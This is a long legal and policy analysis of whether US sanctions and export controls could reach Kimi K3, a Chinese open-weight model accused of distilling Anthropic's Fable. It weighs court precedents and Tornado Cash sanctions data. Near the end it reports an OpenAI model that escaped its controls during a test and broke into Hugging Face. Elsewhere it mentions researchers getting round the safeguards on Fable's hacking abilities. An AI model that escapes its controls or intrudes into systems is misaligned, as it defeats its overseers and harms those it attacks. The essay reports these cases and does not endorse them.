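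Few AI companies are so purely American, and many have foreign shareholders. Read most literally, IEEPA's phrase "any interest" could include a Canadian's shares in a Californian AI company. In practice, OFAC blocks the property of parties it has listed, and its rules automatically treat a company as blocked only if listed parties own at least half of it. If a listed investor held 5 percent of the company, OFAC would probably block the shares but not the model.

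*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* suggests that weights may be a compressed copy of the texts used in training. If so, the people who wrote those texts, many of them foreign, might have rights in the weights. Courts would probably resist treating every large model as partly foreign property on this basis, because IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest would then exclude almost no model. An American company that builds on K3 has more reason to worry, because Moonshot's licence expressly claims rights in derivative works.

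This limit applies only to the blocking power. Export law does not require a foreign interest, because it restricts what Americans send abroad. In 2026 the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable, the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model rather than chips, according to Lawfare. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. The Commerce Department would therefore have much more power over an American developer's weights before publication than after.

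## Whether the information exemption and free-speech law protect published weights

OFAC may be unable to stop Americans from downloading or sharing Kimi K3 even if Moonshot keeps an interest in every copy. IEEPA denies the President any authority to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information. The First Amendment sets a separate limit that also binds Congress. No court has decided whether either covers model weights.

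### From seized magazines to CD-ROMs

Congress added the exemption to IEEPA in 1988 through the Berman Amendment. US officials had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for publications from Cuba. Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recounted in *Marland v. Trump* (2020) that the government had routinely defended such measures as side effects of a commercial embargo. In her view, Congress rejected that defence by including the word "indirectly" in the exemption.

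In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to its open-ended list of examples, which also includes publications, films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds. *Legislative History Berman Amendment* reproduces the conference report, where the change appears under the heading "Free Trade in Ideas". According to the report, no embargo should restrict the import or export of information that the First Amendment protects.

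The exemption covers commercial deals too. In *Kalantari v. NITV* (2003), a federal appeals court held that it allowed a buyer to acquire exclusive US rights to Iranian films despite the embargo on Iran. In *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), another appeals court gave the example that the government would be unlawfully restricting imports indirectly if it let Americans import publications but made them pay the seller through a blocked account. If weights count as informational materials, OFAC could face the same objection for allowing downloads of K3 but freezing the licence fees.

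### Finished works and custom work

OFAC reads the exemption more narrowly. Its Iran rules, which FindLaw reproduces, exclude from it material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. They also exclude marketing, business consulting and the "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of existing works. An American can therefore buy a finished Iranian film under the exemption, but cannot rely on it to pay the director an advance for the next one.

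The same rules do not exempt royalties on income from improvements that Americans make to a foreign work. If OFAC applied similar rules to Moonshot, a US company that fine-tuned K3 and shared the resulting revenue with Moonshot would have trouble using the exemption. A company that paid only for the finished model would have a stronger claim to it.

An appeals court upheld OFAC's limit in 2011, in the case of Ali Amirnazmi, a US and Iranian citizen whom a jury had convicted of breaking the Iran embargo, among other crimes. His company marketed ChemPlan, a planning program for the chemical industry. The judges held that the exemption did not cover ChemPlan. According to *Court upholds Iranian trade sanctions* (2011), a blog post on the decision, they considered it a "dynamic" tool because it projected demand from variables that the user chose.

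*Amirnazmi* is probably the government's best precedent on weights because K3, like the software in that case, produces nothing until a user gives it input, and its output depends on that input. But the judges justified OFAC's limit on the exemption by distinguishing mass-produced material, which OFAC may not regulate, from material made to one buyer's specifications. Moonshot gives everyone the same 96 files, so under that distinction the exemption would cover the download but not a version of K3 that Moonshot had trained for a particular buyer.

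The judges in *Amirnazmi* also asked only whether OFAC's limit was a permissible reading of the statute, which is no longer enough after *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court said there that earlier decisions based on *Chevron* generally remain precedents, so *Amirnazmi* still binds trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but judges elsewhere could reject the limit.

### The 2020 orders against TikTok

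President Trump used IEEPA against the video app TikTok in August 2020 because of its Chinese owner, ByteDance. The Commerce Department then listed five kinds of business dealings it planned to prohibit. App stores would have had to stop distributing and updating the app on 27 September, and hosting companies to drop it on 12 November. The fifth prohibition would have barred other software in the United States from using TikTok's "constituent code".

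None of the prohibitions took effect. Carl Nichols, a judge on the US District Court for the District of Columbia, blocked the app-store ban in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) on 27 September, hours before it was due to start. On 30 October Beetlestone blocked the November prohibitions in a suit by three people who earned money from their TikTok videos. On 7 December Nichols blocked all five prohibitions.

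The government did not dispute before Judge Nichols that the videos were informational materials. It argued that it was regulating deals between companies, not the users themselves. Both judges rejected that argument, but they disagreed about what makes a restriction indirect.

Beetlestone judged the prohibitions by their effect, whether or not the government intended it. They would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with over 600 million users abroad. She accepted that some sanctions affect information too slightly to violate the exemption. For example, freezing a company's assets might make publishing harder without violating it.

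Judge Nichols of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held in his December 2020 opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* that a rule regulates information indirectly if controlling information is one of the government's stated goals. The government had said it wanted to prevent China from getting Americans' data and to stop Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. Both goals concerned information, so he concluded that the prohibitions were probably unlawful.

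He used the *New York Times* to illustrate the difference. The government might not be regulating news if it shut the newspaper down for smuggling drugs alongside its copies, but it would be if it cut off the paper's ink suppliers, banks or web hosts to stop Russian propaganda. He also called OFAC's limit on the exemption unreasonable, because a rule about marketing services could still be meant to control information.

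These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, who had to decide only whether the challengers were likely to win. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021 before an appeals court ruled on either case.

### What the two tests would mean for K3

A listing of Moonshot for distillation would have a good chance of passing Nichols's test if officials consistently described it as a penalty for theft. Any fall in downloads would then be a side effect. But the comparison with a newspaper that smuggled drugs is imperfect, because the drugs were separate from the news, while the abilities that Moonshot allegedly took are part of K3. The government might struggle to explain a ban on K3 without saying that it wanted to keep the weights out of the country.

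Officials have already given reasons that would make a sanctions order harder to defend before Nichols. A State Department spokesperson told CNBC that Chinese models "are designed to advance Beijing's narratives", according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. If an order repeated that reason, Nichols would probably treat it like the propaganda goal in the TikTok order.

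Under Beetlestone's test, the government's reasons would matter less than the measure it chose. She would probably uphold an order that froze Moonshot's bank accounts, since people could still download K3. A ban on hosting K3 would be much harder to defend.

The government could also cite a 2014 law that lets the President use IEEPA to block the property of foreigners who engage in economic espionage in cyberspace. The accusation against Moonshot fits that description fairly well, but both judges found that the law creates no exception for publications. Their reasoning would also affect a supply-chain rule for AI, because such a rule would use the same 2019 emergency declaration as the TikTok prohibitions.

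The main weakness of the TikTok rulings as precedents is that the judges protected the videos rather than the app, and weights might resemble the app more. The judges blocked the ban on using TikTok's code because the restrictions as a whole would have cut off the videos. They never asked whether the code itself was information.

### A file of information or a working tool

The argument that weights are information starts with the exemption's wording, which covers "any information" in any format. Congress listed CD-ROMs among its examples, and they were a common way of selling software in 1994. K3 is a finished work that its author has published in identical copies, like a book or a film. Researchers also download weights to examine them and to repeat others' experiments.

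The government would answer that the examples in the statute are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to, or the discs and tapes that hold them, while K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers that nobody reads. Downloaders mostly want K3 because it can write and program for them, and a court could decide that Congress did not mean to exempt such a product, just as it did not mean to exempt machine tools.

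Officials have acted on a narrow reading of the information exemption. A Justice Department rule on sales of Americans' data to China and other countries limits the exemption to "expressive material" and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive", according to the eCFR's *Information or informational materials*. The Commerce Department also evidently thought it could ban Kaspersky's antivirus program in 2024 under IEEPA.

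The Justice Department's definition would exclude most weights from the exemption, but courts would give it less deference after *Loper Bright* than before. The statute has no word like "expressive", and much printed information, such as engineering handbooks, is technical. But if every digital file counts as information, the President could hardly use IEEPA against any imported software, and judges would probably look for a limit that avoids this.

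Protection may extend to passing on a finished file but not to operating a service. Moonshot's paid online service looks unprotected, because each answer is custom-made and doesn't exist until a customer asks for it. The downloadable weights have a much better claim to protection. A cloud company that runs K3 for its own customers falls in between, since it needs the finished weights but earns its money by running them.

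If the exemption covers the weights, several doubts about a listing of Moonshot would largely disappear. People could download K3 from Moonshot's own page, and a large host could argue that its licence agreement was part of importing a finished work.

### Why the export carve-out hardly affects incoming weights

Congress allowed the government to restrict exports covered by certain export-control laws, even if they contain information. OFAC's Iran rules therefore exclude controlled items from the exemption "with respect to exports", as CustomsMobile's *Information or informational materials* shows. An American who downloads K3 from a server abroad is importing it, so the exclusion would not apply.

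OFAC's Cuba rules lack the words about exports, according to the text on CustomsMobile, so they could in theory exclude an import from the exemption. But they rest mainly on the older Trading with the Enemy Act, and the software they mention is not "publicly available", whereas anyone can download K3.

A different gap in the exemption might help the government more. The exemption protects imports and exports, so OFAC could try to prohibit only the copying of K3 between Americans within the country, which involves no import. The best counterargument is that such a rule would indirectly control imports, because there is little point in importing a publication that nobody may share. Whether that argument succeeds under Nichols's test would depend on why the government made the rule.

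The carve-out matters more for weights going abroad. If an American engineer improved K3 and sent the result privately to Moonshot, the exemption might not cover the transfer, because the Commerce Department could control the file. If the engineer published the file instead, export law would probably not apply.

### Published software and the 2025 rule on weights

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover nearly everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere, according to the list in *Items Subject to the EAR*, so they cover even a Chinese model while it is on an American server. Section 734.7 excludes software or technology that is published, meaning that the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

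K3 probably qualifies despite its terms for large hosts, because its licence lets people pass on copies. A licence that let only approved researchers download the weights would probably not qualify, even if thousands were approved.

The Biden administration followed the same approach when it wrote the first US export controls on model weights, in January 2025. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It covered other models only if their training had used more than a set amount of computing. Companies could not export the covered weights to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, and elsewhere they could store them only in data centres that met strict security standards.

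The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Some lawyers call it rescinded and others only unenforced, but the government does not apply it. The exemption is still useful evidence of how officials saw the problem, because the administration that wrote the rule considered weights dangerous enough to control but did not try to control them after publication.

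### The June 2026 order on Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, restricting two models whose weights had not been published. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

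Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable had been open to the public for only a few days. Those days gave Moonshot slightly more time to query Fable before announcing K3.

Using a model over the internet does not transfer its weights, which made it legally difficult to treat that use as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, under the regulations, showing something to a foreigner counts as an export only if it reveals the technology. A user of Fable sees an answer, not the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such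 use.

The government's best reply would be that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a program's machine-readable form, with difficulty, and the regulations still do not treat showing that form to a foreigner as an export.

Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion for published software as a plausible defence for Anthropic. That seems doubtful, because Fable was widely available as a service but nobody outside the company received software they could copy or redistribute. The exclusion fits K3 much better.

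Anthropic did not sue, but Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, did. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded both export law and IEEPA. It also argued that Fable is informational material, which may be the first time anyone has made that argument to a court about an AI model.

On 26 June the department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, so the government could argue that Legion's case is moot. Legion could answer, as the Tornado Cash users did, that officials could issue the same order again.

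Even a ruling for Legion might not help people who use K3. The judge could find that remote access is not an export, and would then not need to decide whether a model is information.

### Code as speech

The idea that publishing software is a form of speech comes largely from court cases about export controls on encryption. In the 1990s the US government classed encryption software as "Auxiliary Military Equipment", according to the trial court's opinion on EFF's website. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and sued when officials told him he needed a licence.

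In *Bernstein*, the trial judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. They stressed that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other and that they were not ruling on all software. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision.

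*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government has more room to regulate code than ordinary text, because code also makes computers perform tasks.

Eric Corley, the publisher of a hackers' magazine, posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court agreed that programs can be speech, even in the form that only computers normally read. But it upheld an order to remove the program because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

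The Tornado Cash users' speech claim failed in Texas in 2023 partly because they could still study and teach the code. A ban on publishing K3's weights would raise the question of whether the government can prohibit publication itself, which the Texas court did not have to decide.

### Are weights like code?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, because people do not use them to communicate with each other the way programmers write and read source code. In a 2026 article that Harvard Law Review quotes, he described the weights as "the actual technology item itself".

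In a related argument, Peter Salib of the University of Houston argues that a model's answers are not the developer's speech, because the developer neither writes them nor knows what they will be. If he is right, the weights are also hard to see as a message from the developer.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson disagree in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use AI in creating their own speech. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that weights can be copyrighted. These positions are compatible because the free-speech argument depends on users' interests, while the copyright argument depends on whether the developer is an author.

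Their argument indirectly supports protecting weights. The government cannot suppress newspapers on the ground that a printing press expresses nothing, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use. Someone who writes with K3 could similarly object to a law that singled out models. The objection would be weaker if the law left many equally good models available.

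A court would probably find that publishing the weights themselves has some First Amendment protection, at least for research. *Corley* extended protection to machine-readable programs, which hardly anyone reads, and scientists who study how models work use weights to check each other's findings. But the protection would probably be weaker than for publishing source code, because nobody wrote the numbers in K3, whereas even a machine-readable program is translated from instructions that a person wrote.

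### Which level of review a ban would face

Even if a court found that weights are speech, a ban on them could still be constitutional. Courts first ask whether the law is content-based, meaning that it restricts speech because of its subject or message. If so, it must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means.

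A content-neutral law restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as preventing noise or fraud, and faces intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary. *Junger* and *Corley* both point to intermediate scrutiny for code.

In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The informational-materials exemption was irrelevant because this was a new statute, not an order under IEEPA. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, reviewed the law under intermediate scrutiny, and upheld it unanimously.

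The majority treated the law as content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, but the majority thought Congress would have passed the law because of the data collection alone. The justices stressed that the ruling was narrow. Justice Gorsuch had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral, though he thought it was constitutional anyway.

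The ruling helps the government because it shows that the government can ban a Chinese-owned service for security reasons without facing strict scrutiny. But the concern about data reaching China applies only to Moonshot's own online service. A copy of K3 on an American company's computers sends nothing to China, so the government would need a different interest, such as deterring theft or preventing hidden flaws in the software. Either could be important enough, but a law meant to keep out Chinese narratives would be content-based.

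Moonshot itself probably could not bring a First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who want its model could bring one. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

The level of review a court would likely apply depends on the measure and the reason for it. The answers below assume that weights have at least some protection as speech.

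| Measure | Likely review | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on paying Moonshot or using its online service | Intermediate at most | Restricts dealings with one company, and the data argument applies |
| Ban on hosting K3 for others | Intermediate if the aim is to punish theft or protect security, strict if it is to suppress a viewpoint | Resembles the TikTok law, but without the flow of data to China |
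| Ban on downloading K3 for private use | Intermediate or strict, depending on the aim | Restricts what Americans can receive, as in *Lamont* |
| Ban on publishing any powerful open weights | Probably intermediate if the aim is to prevent harmful uses | *Junger* and *Corley* allow more regulation of what code does |

Intermediate scrutiny would still be a serious test for a ban on hosting or downloading. The government would have to explain why freezing payments to Moonshot was not enough to deter theft, and why an American who studies K3 offline should lose access. It could answer that free distribution also rewards the thief by building its reputation. That argument is reasonable for restricting Moonshot's own page, but weaker for deleting copies posted by people unconnected to it.

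A general ban on publishing powerful weights would also cover American developers, who have First Amendment rights. If it required them to get permission first, they could call it a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that courts distrust most. This objection persuaded the two appeals judges in *Bernstein*, who thought that officials had too much discretion and that applicants couldn't easily get a court to review decisions. Congress could reduce the problem by defining the dangerous abilities precisely, setting short deadlines for decisions and letting developers appeal to a judge.

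## What sanctions achieve once software has been published

Even if courts uphold a ban on software, it can fail in practice when people already have copies. The Tornado Cash sanctions are the best available test of this, because the mixer's pools ran unchanged throughout and anyone can count the deposits on Ethereum's public ledger. Use of the mixer fell by about 90% within two months, stayed low for two and a half years and rose again after Treasury lifted the sanctions.

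### How far use of the mixer fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity in the ether pools before and after the listing, using data from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell 74 percent, from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals fell 69 percent. The number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three-quarters. TORN, the project's token, lost 60 percent of its market value within days. Its price had reached a local peak the day before the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the listing.

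Most other counts show a steeper fall. Cristodaro and colleagues found a drop of more than 90 percent within a month on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. The analytics firm TRM Labs also found a 90 percent drop, according to CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Trading Volumes Nosedived 90% After U.S. Sanctions* (2023). *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026), a University of Cambridge article, reported a 97 percent fall in daily transactions for the main version of the mixer. The New York figure is lower partly because its baseline goes back to early 2020, when few people used Tornado Cash. Chainalysis found that the money flowing into the mixer fell by 68 percent, but it looked only at the first 30 days, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*.

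None of these studies had a proper control group. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that a similar, unsanctioned mixer would have made a useful comparison. Deposits also rise and fall with cryptocurrency prices and the timing of large thefts. But the drop began on all three blockchains in the week of the listing, so it is unlikely that something else caused it.

BNB Smart Chain and Polygon lost nearly as large a share of their activity as Ethereum, although they depended less on American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that the major wallet programs used the same compliance software on every blockchain. Sanctions can therefore discourage people who aren't subject to US law, at least when they rely on the same tools as Americans.

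### What came back after the delisting

*Tornado Cash is coming back?*, by the data vendor Bitquery, covers the longest period, with a count of deposits up to 12 August 2026. The table gives its figures for the ether pools.

| Quarter | Deposits | Ether deposited | Ether in the pools at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022, the last full quarter before the listing | 22,498 | 609,614 | 213,623 |
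| October–December 2022 | 3,004 | 63,200 | 100,862 |
| January–March 2025, ending with the delisting | 4,398 | 61,573 | 146,048 |
| April–June 2025 | 9,520 | 195,035 | 153,816 |
| October–December 2025 | 17,488 | 323,238 | 316,375 |
| April–June 2026 | 13,260 | 174,869 | 232,024 |

In April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, deposits rose 69 percent and the number of wallets making them more than doubled. The timing suggests that legal risk had kept many people away. Cristodaro and colleagues found no substantial rebound, though their data end on 19 June 2025. Even by Bitquery's count, the second quarter of 2025 had fewer than half as many deposits as spring 2022.

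The two sources also disagree about the money left in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that balances kept falling after the listing. This seems to be a mistake for Ethereum, because their own deposit and withdrawal totals imply that about 148,000 ETH remained in June 2025, up from the roughly 88,000 ETH that Bitquery found at the end of September 2022. Brownworth and colleagues also found that money flowed back in while the sanctions were still in force, as did Wu and Bear.

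In July 2026 the mixer had its busiest month ever, with 11,419 deposits, but that total is a poor measure of ordinary use. Nearly two-thirds of the deposits were of 0.1 ETH, the smallest size, and together they made up 0.6 percent of the ether deposited. On 23 July, a single thief supplied $44 million of the roughly $57 million deposited, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). Bitquery estimates that about a third fewer people use the mixer than before the sanctions, but this estimate is rough because it is based on wallets, and one person can have many.

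### Why losing lawful users makes a mixer worse

People who leave a mixer also weaken the privacy of those who stay, even if the pools still hold many deposits. If a single thief made 400 of the 1,000 deposits in a pool, an observer who attributed every withdrawal to the thief would be right about 40 percent of the time. If each deposit came from a different person, attributing every withdrawal to any one of them would be right one time in a thousand.

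Something like this happened to Tornado Cash. The pools hold more ether than before the sanctions, which in theory means better cover. But according to Bitquery, the hundred largest depositing wallets supplied 42 percent of the ether after the delisting, up from 24 percent before the listing. Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors whose money came from a centralised exchange, where customers normally have to identify themselves, fell from about 14 percent to under 3 percent. This suggests that cautious, law-abiding users left. It does not prove that those who stayed were criminals, because most of their money came from addresses that nobody has labelled either way.

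Nadler and Schär (2023), in *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy*, estimated that about 70 percent of the mixer's volume before the sanctions was not illicit, as Wu and Bear report. This agrees fairly well with EFF's statement that about a third of uses were allegedly illegal. The amount of ether deposited per quarter fell by about 90 percent. If the estimate also holds for spring 2022, criminals accounted for at most 30 percentage points of that fall, even if all of them left, so at least two-thirds of the lost use was lawful. The true lawful share could have been lower that spring, because the Lazarus Group was then moving the proceeds of its record theft.

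Some criminals kept using Tornado Cash after it was sanctioned. According to a 2025 study that Wu and Bear cite, attackers used it in 78 percent of security incidents on Ethereum between the listing and mid-2025. But CoinDesk reported in October 2023 that North Korean hackers had mostly moved to other mixers. Both can be true, because a count of incidents gives a small theft the same weight as a huge one. Wu and Bear conclude that lawful users left and criminals adapted. They also accept that the sanctions made criminals' work harder, since the authorities later sanctioned or seized some of the mixers that criminals had moved to.

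For a government that mainly wanted to hinder North Korea, the sanctions were a partial success. The Lazarus Group lost a large, convenient pool of users to hide among, and the alternatives it turned to were less secure. But the sanctions achieved this by driving away users Treasury had no wish to punish.

### The companies that build Ethereum's blocks

A transaction takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, a batch of transactions that joins Ethereum's ledger. Companies called builders assemble most blocks, and intermediaries called relays pass them to the validators who propose them to the network. Builders, relays and validators could all refuse transactions involving listed addresses, though OFAC gave them little guidance on whether they had to.

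Many relays refused transactions involving addresses on OFAC's list. In November 2022, about 80 percent of blocks came through relays that followed the list, but the share later fell to 27 percent as validators switched to relays that did not filter (The Block, *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*). *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) also reports an early share above 80 percent among blocks that passed through relays, and notes that every filtering relay let some transactions involving listed addresses through.

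Filtering continued after the delisting. MEV Watch, a site that campaigns against filtering, has since attributed about 39 percent of relay deliveries to relays that filter. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because several relays can deliver the same block. These relays presumably now filter only the addresses that OFAC still lists, such as Roman Semenov's.

The filtering delayed sanctioned transactions by seconds. *SoK* (2022), a review of how companies profit from arranging Ethereum's blocks, measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. Even if four in five blocks had excluded sanctioned transactions, each would still have gone through in about a minute on average, because Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus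 Mechanism*, similarly concluded that partial enforcement cannot keep sanctioned transactions off the network.

Builders came closer to actually blocking Tornado Cash in August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues found that builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions late that month. From then until December, one company, Titan Builder, assembled nearly all the large builders' blocks that still contained these transactions, although it built only about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks that year.

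Brownworth and colleagues attribute the change to Judge Pitman's ruling of 17 August, which made the law clearer. That is plausible, since the same builders had ignored the listing for a year. But prosecutors unsealed the charges against Storm and Semenov on 23 August, and fear of prosecution could have had the same effect. Money does not seem to explain why some companies carried on, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees.

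### A downloaded model needs no crowd

If 90 percent of Kimi K3's users deleted it, the remaining copies would write and program as well as before. Sanctions on K3 therefore could not cause the kind of decline they caused in Tornado Cash, where each user who left gave others a reason to leave.

Popularity still helps a model somewhat, because users write software for it, find its faults and publish improved versions. A smaller community would do less of this, but the difference would take months to notice, and by then many users would have moved to a newer model. Moonshot, for example, released K2 in July 2025 and replaced it with K3 a year later.

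Age thus reduces a published model's usefulness more than the loss of other users does. A Tornado Cash pool from 2020 does the same job as a new one, but a model from 2020 is of little use today. Sanctions that did not affect existing copies of K3 could still matter if they prevented or delayed its successor.

### What sanctions could still reach

The listing affected the mixer by deterring people and companies that had something to lose. Bitquery found that three of the largest relayers, the intermediaries who send withdrawals for a fee, handled their last withdrawal within days of the announcement. Seven of the ten largest never returned. AI models also have intermediaries, and K3 depends on them more than most models do because of its size.

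K3's 2.8 trillion numbers take up 1.4 terabytes, even at half a byte each. An inexpensive external drive can store that much, so plenty of people could keep a copy. But running the model at a useful speed requires holding the numbers in fast memory, and a well-equipped home computer with 64 gigabytes could hold less than 5 percent of them. Most people who use K3 therefore have to go through a company that owns or rents a server full of specialised chips.

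The table shows where sanctions could have an effect if OFAC listed Moonshot and the companies concerned complied, whether or not the law clearly required them to.

| Pressure point | What sanctions could do | What would limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | Remove the official page and make trustworthy copies harder to find | Copies already exist on other sites and private drives |
| Cloud hosts | Cut off most small users, who cannot run K3 themselves | Hosts abroad, and customers who rent a server and install K3 on it |
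| Moonshot's paid online service | End American sales | Sales in China and elsewhere |
| Business customers | Make banks, insurers and government suppliers drop K3 | Companies that use it only internally and see little risk |
| Moonshot's money and partners | Deter foreign investors and banks, and stop US suppliers | Chinese investors and state support |
| The next release | Leave Moonshot less money and fewer partners for K4 | Other Chinese developers can take its place |

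Cloud hosts are probably the strongest of these pressure points for K3. A few large companies could stop offering it in a day, as GitHub and Infura did with Tornado Cash in 2022. This would have much less effect on customers who rented a bare server and installed K3 themselves, because the cloud company might not know which model they were running. Hosts hardly matter for models small enough to run on a laptop. K3 will also depend less on hosts as hardware improves and engineers learn to compress models further.

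Sanctions that rely on intermediaries can fail if even one keeps providing the service. Titan built only about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, but that was enough to keep the mixer working for everyone. A single willing cloud company in another country could likewise offer K3 to customers around the world. Large American businesses would probably avoid that service but a hacker would not, so sanctions work best against users who worry about legal consequences.

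Foreign businesses may also be harder to deter than Tornado Cash's foreign users were. Someone who withdrew ether from Tornado Cash usually had to send it somewhere, and the next exchange could reject it. A German manufacturer that runs K3 on its own server doesn't have this problem because its customers never see which model wrote its software. Treasury could threaten foreign companies with penalties for dealing with Moonshot, but a company that has only downloaded the files may have no dealings to punish.

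### What the loss would cost

Cautious companies would probably drop more than the law required, as they did in the 2022 takedowns. A model hub that feared liability might remove American models built on K3 as well as K3 itself. Wu and Bear found that average daily transactions across all Ethereum privacy tools fell by 48 percent, and they argue that legal uncertainty scared users away from the entire sector. This is weaker evidence of overreach than the takedowns, because the total includes Tornado Cash, whose own collapse could explain most of the fall.

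Security work would suffer in particular. According to Just Security, the intruder in the Hugging Face break-in was an OpenAI model that had escaped its controls during a test. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open model because safeguards on American models had blocked the work. A defender can ask an American company to relax its safeguards, but may not have time to wait for an answer. Open models are useful in an emergency partly because defenders can use them without asking permission.

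Sanctions on Chinese models would hurt Americans more than anyone else. American startups that build on these cheap models would have to pay more for an alternative, while competitors in Europe and Asia could keep using the cheaper ones. How much more would depend on the substitutes. Nvidia, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI all publish open models, so a company that had to stop using K3 would not necessarily have to buy access to a closed model. It would have to accept any remaining gap in quality and repeat any fine-tuning it had done.

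The letter asking Washington not to restrict Chinese open models suggests that restrictions would harm the companies that use them. At first 179 AI companies signed it, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. OpenAI's signature is the strongest evidence, because the company has complained about distillation and competes with the models it wants to keep legal.

### Sanctions as deterrence

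Supporters of sanctions can accept that K3 cannot be recalled and still argue that a penalty would deter Moonshot and other developers from future theft. Bessent's slogan, "Open source is not open season on American IP", is about conduct, not removing files. Anthropic takes a similar position. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights, according to Just Security, but wants policies to stop distillation by companies based in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". Because Anthropic is the alleged victim and would gain from losing a cheap rival, its argument deserves close scrutiny, but that interest does not refute it.

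Moonshot is easier to deter with sanctions than the Lazarus Group was, because it wants foreign customers, investors and chips and could lose all three. The Lazarus Group's North Korean thieves wanted only to move stolen money and had no lawful business to protect. Training a model like K3 also takes a great deal of capital, so a developer cannot easily disappear and start again under another name.

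Deterrence works only if a developer can avoid the penalty by behaving well. If officials listed every leading Chinese developer, or listed Moonshot on thin evidence, a rival that had never distilled an American model would learn that honesty offered no protection. Sanctions for distilling Fable could have the same effect, even if Moonshot had distilled earlier models, because it had so little time to use Fable. Fedasiuk's proposal to reserve penalties for industrial-scale fraud is more promising, provided that officials publish enough evidence for other companies to see what conduct is penalized.

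Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July 2026, and Moonshot published K3's weights six days later. This is only weak, early evidence against deterrence, because Moonshot had already announced the model and a threat does less harm than an actual listing. But it does show that, for Moonshot, the prospect of sanctions did not outweigh the benefits of release.

A listing might also change what developers publish rather than how they train. A company that expected sanctions could keep its next model closed and sell access in countries where American penalties matter less. US officials who worry about foreign influence might welcome that. But researchers and defenders would lose a model they could inspect, and the distillation could continue.

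Deposits to the mixer began to recover within weeks of the delisting, so deterrence lasted only as long as people believed in the penalty. Treasury would probably have to keep a developer on the sanctions list for years, and win in court, to have a lasting effect on the industry's behavior.

### Safety testing and procurement rules

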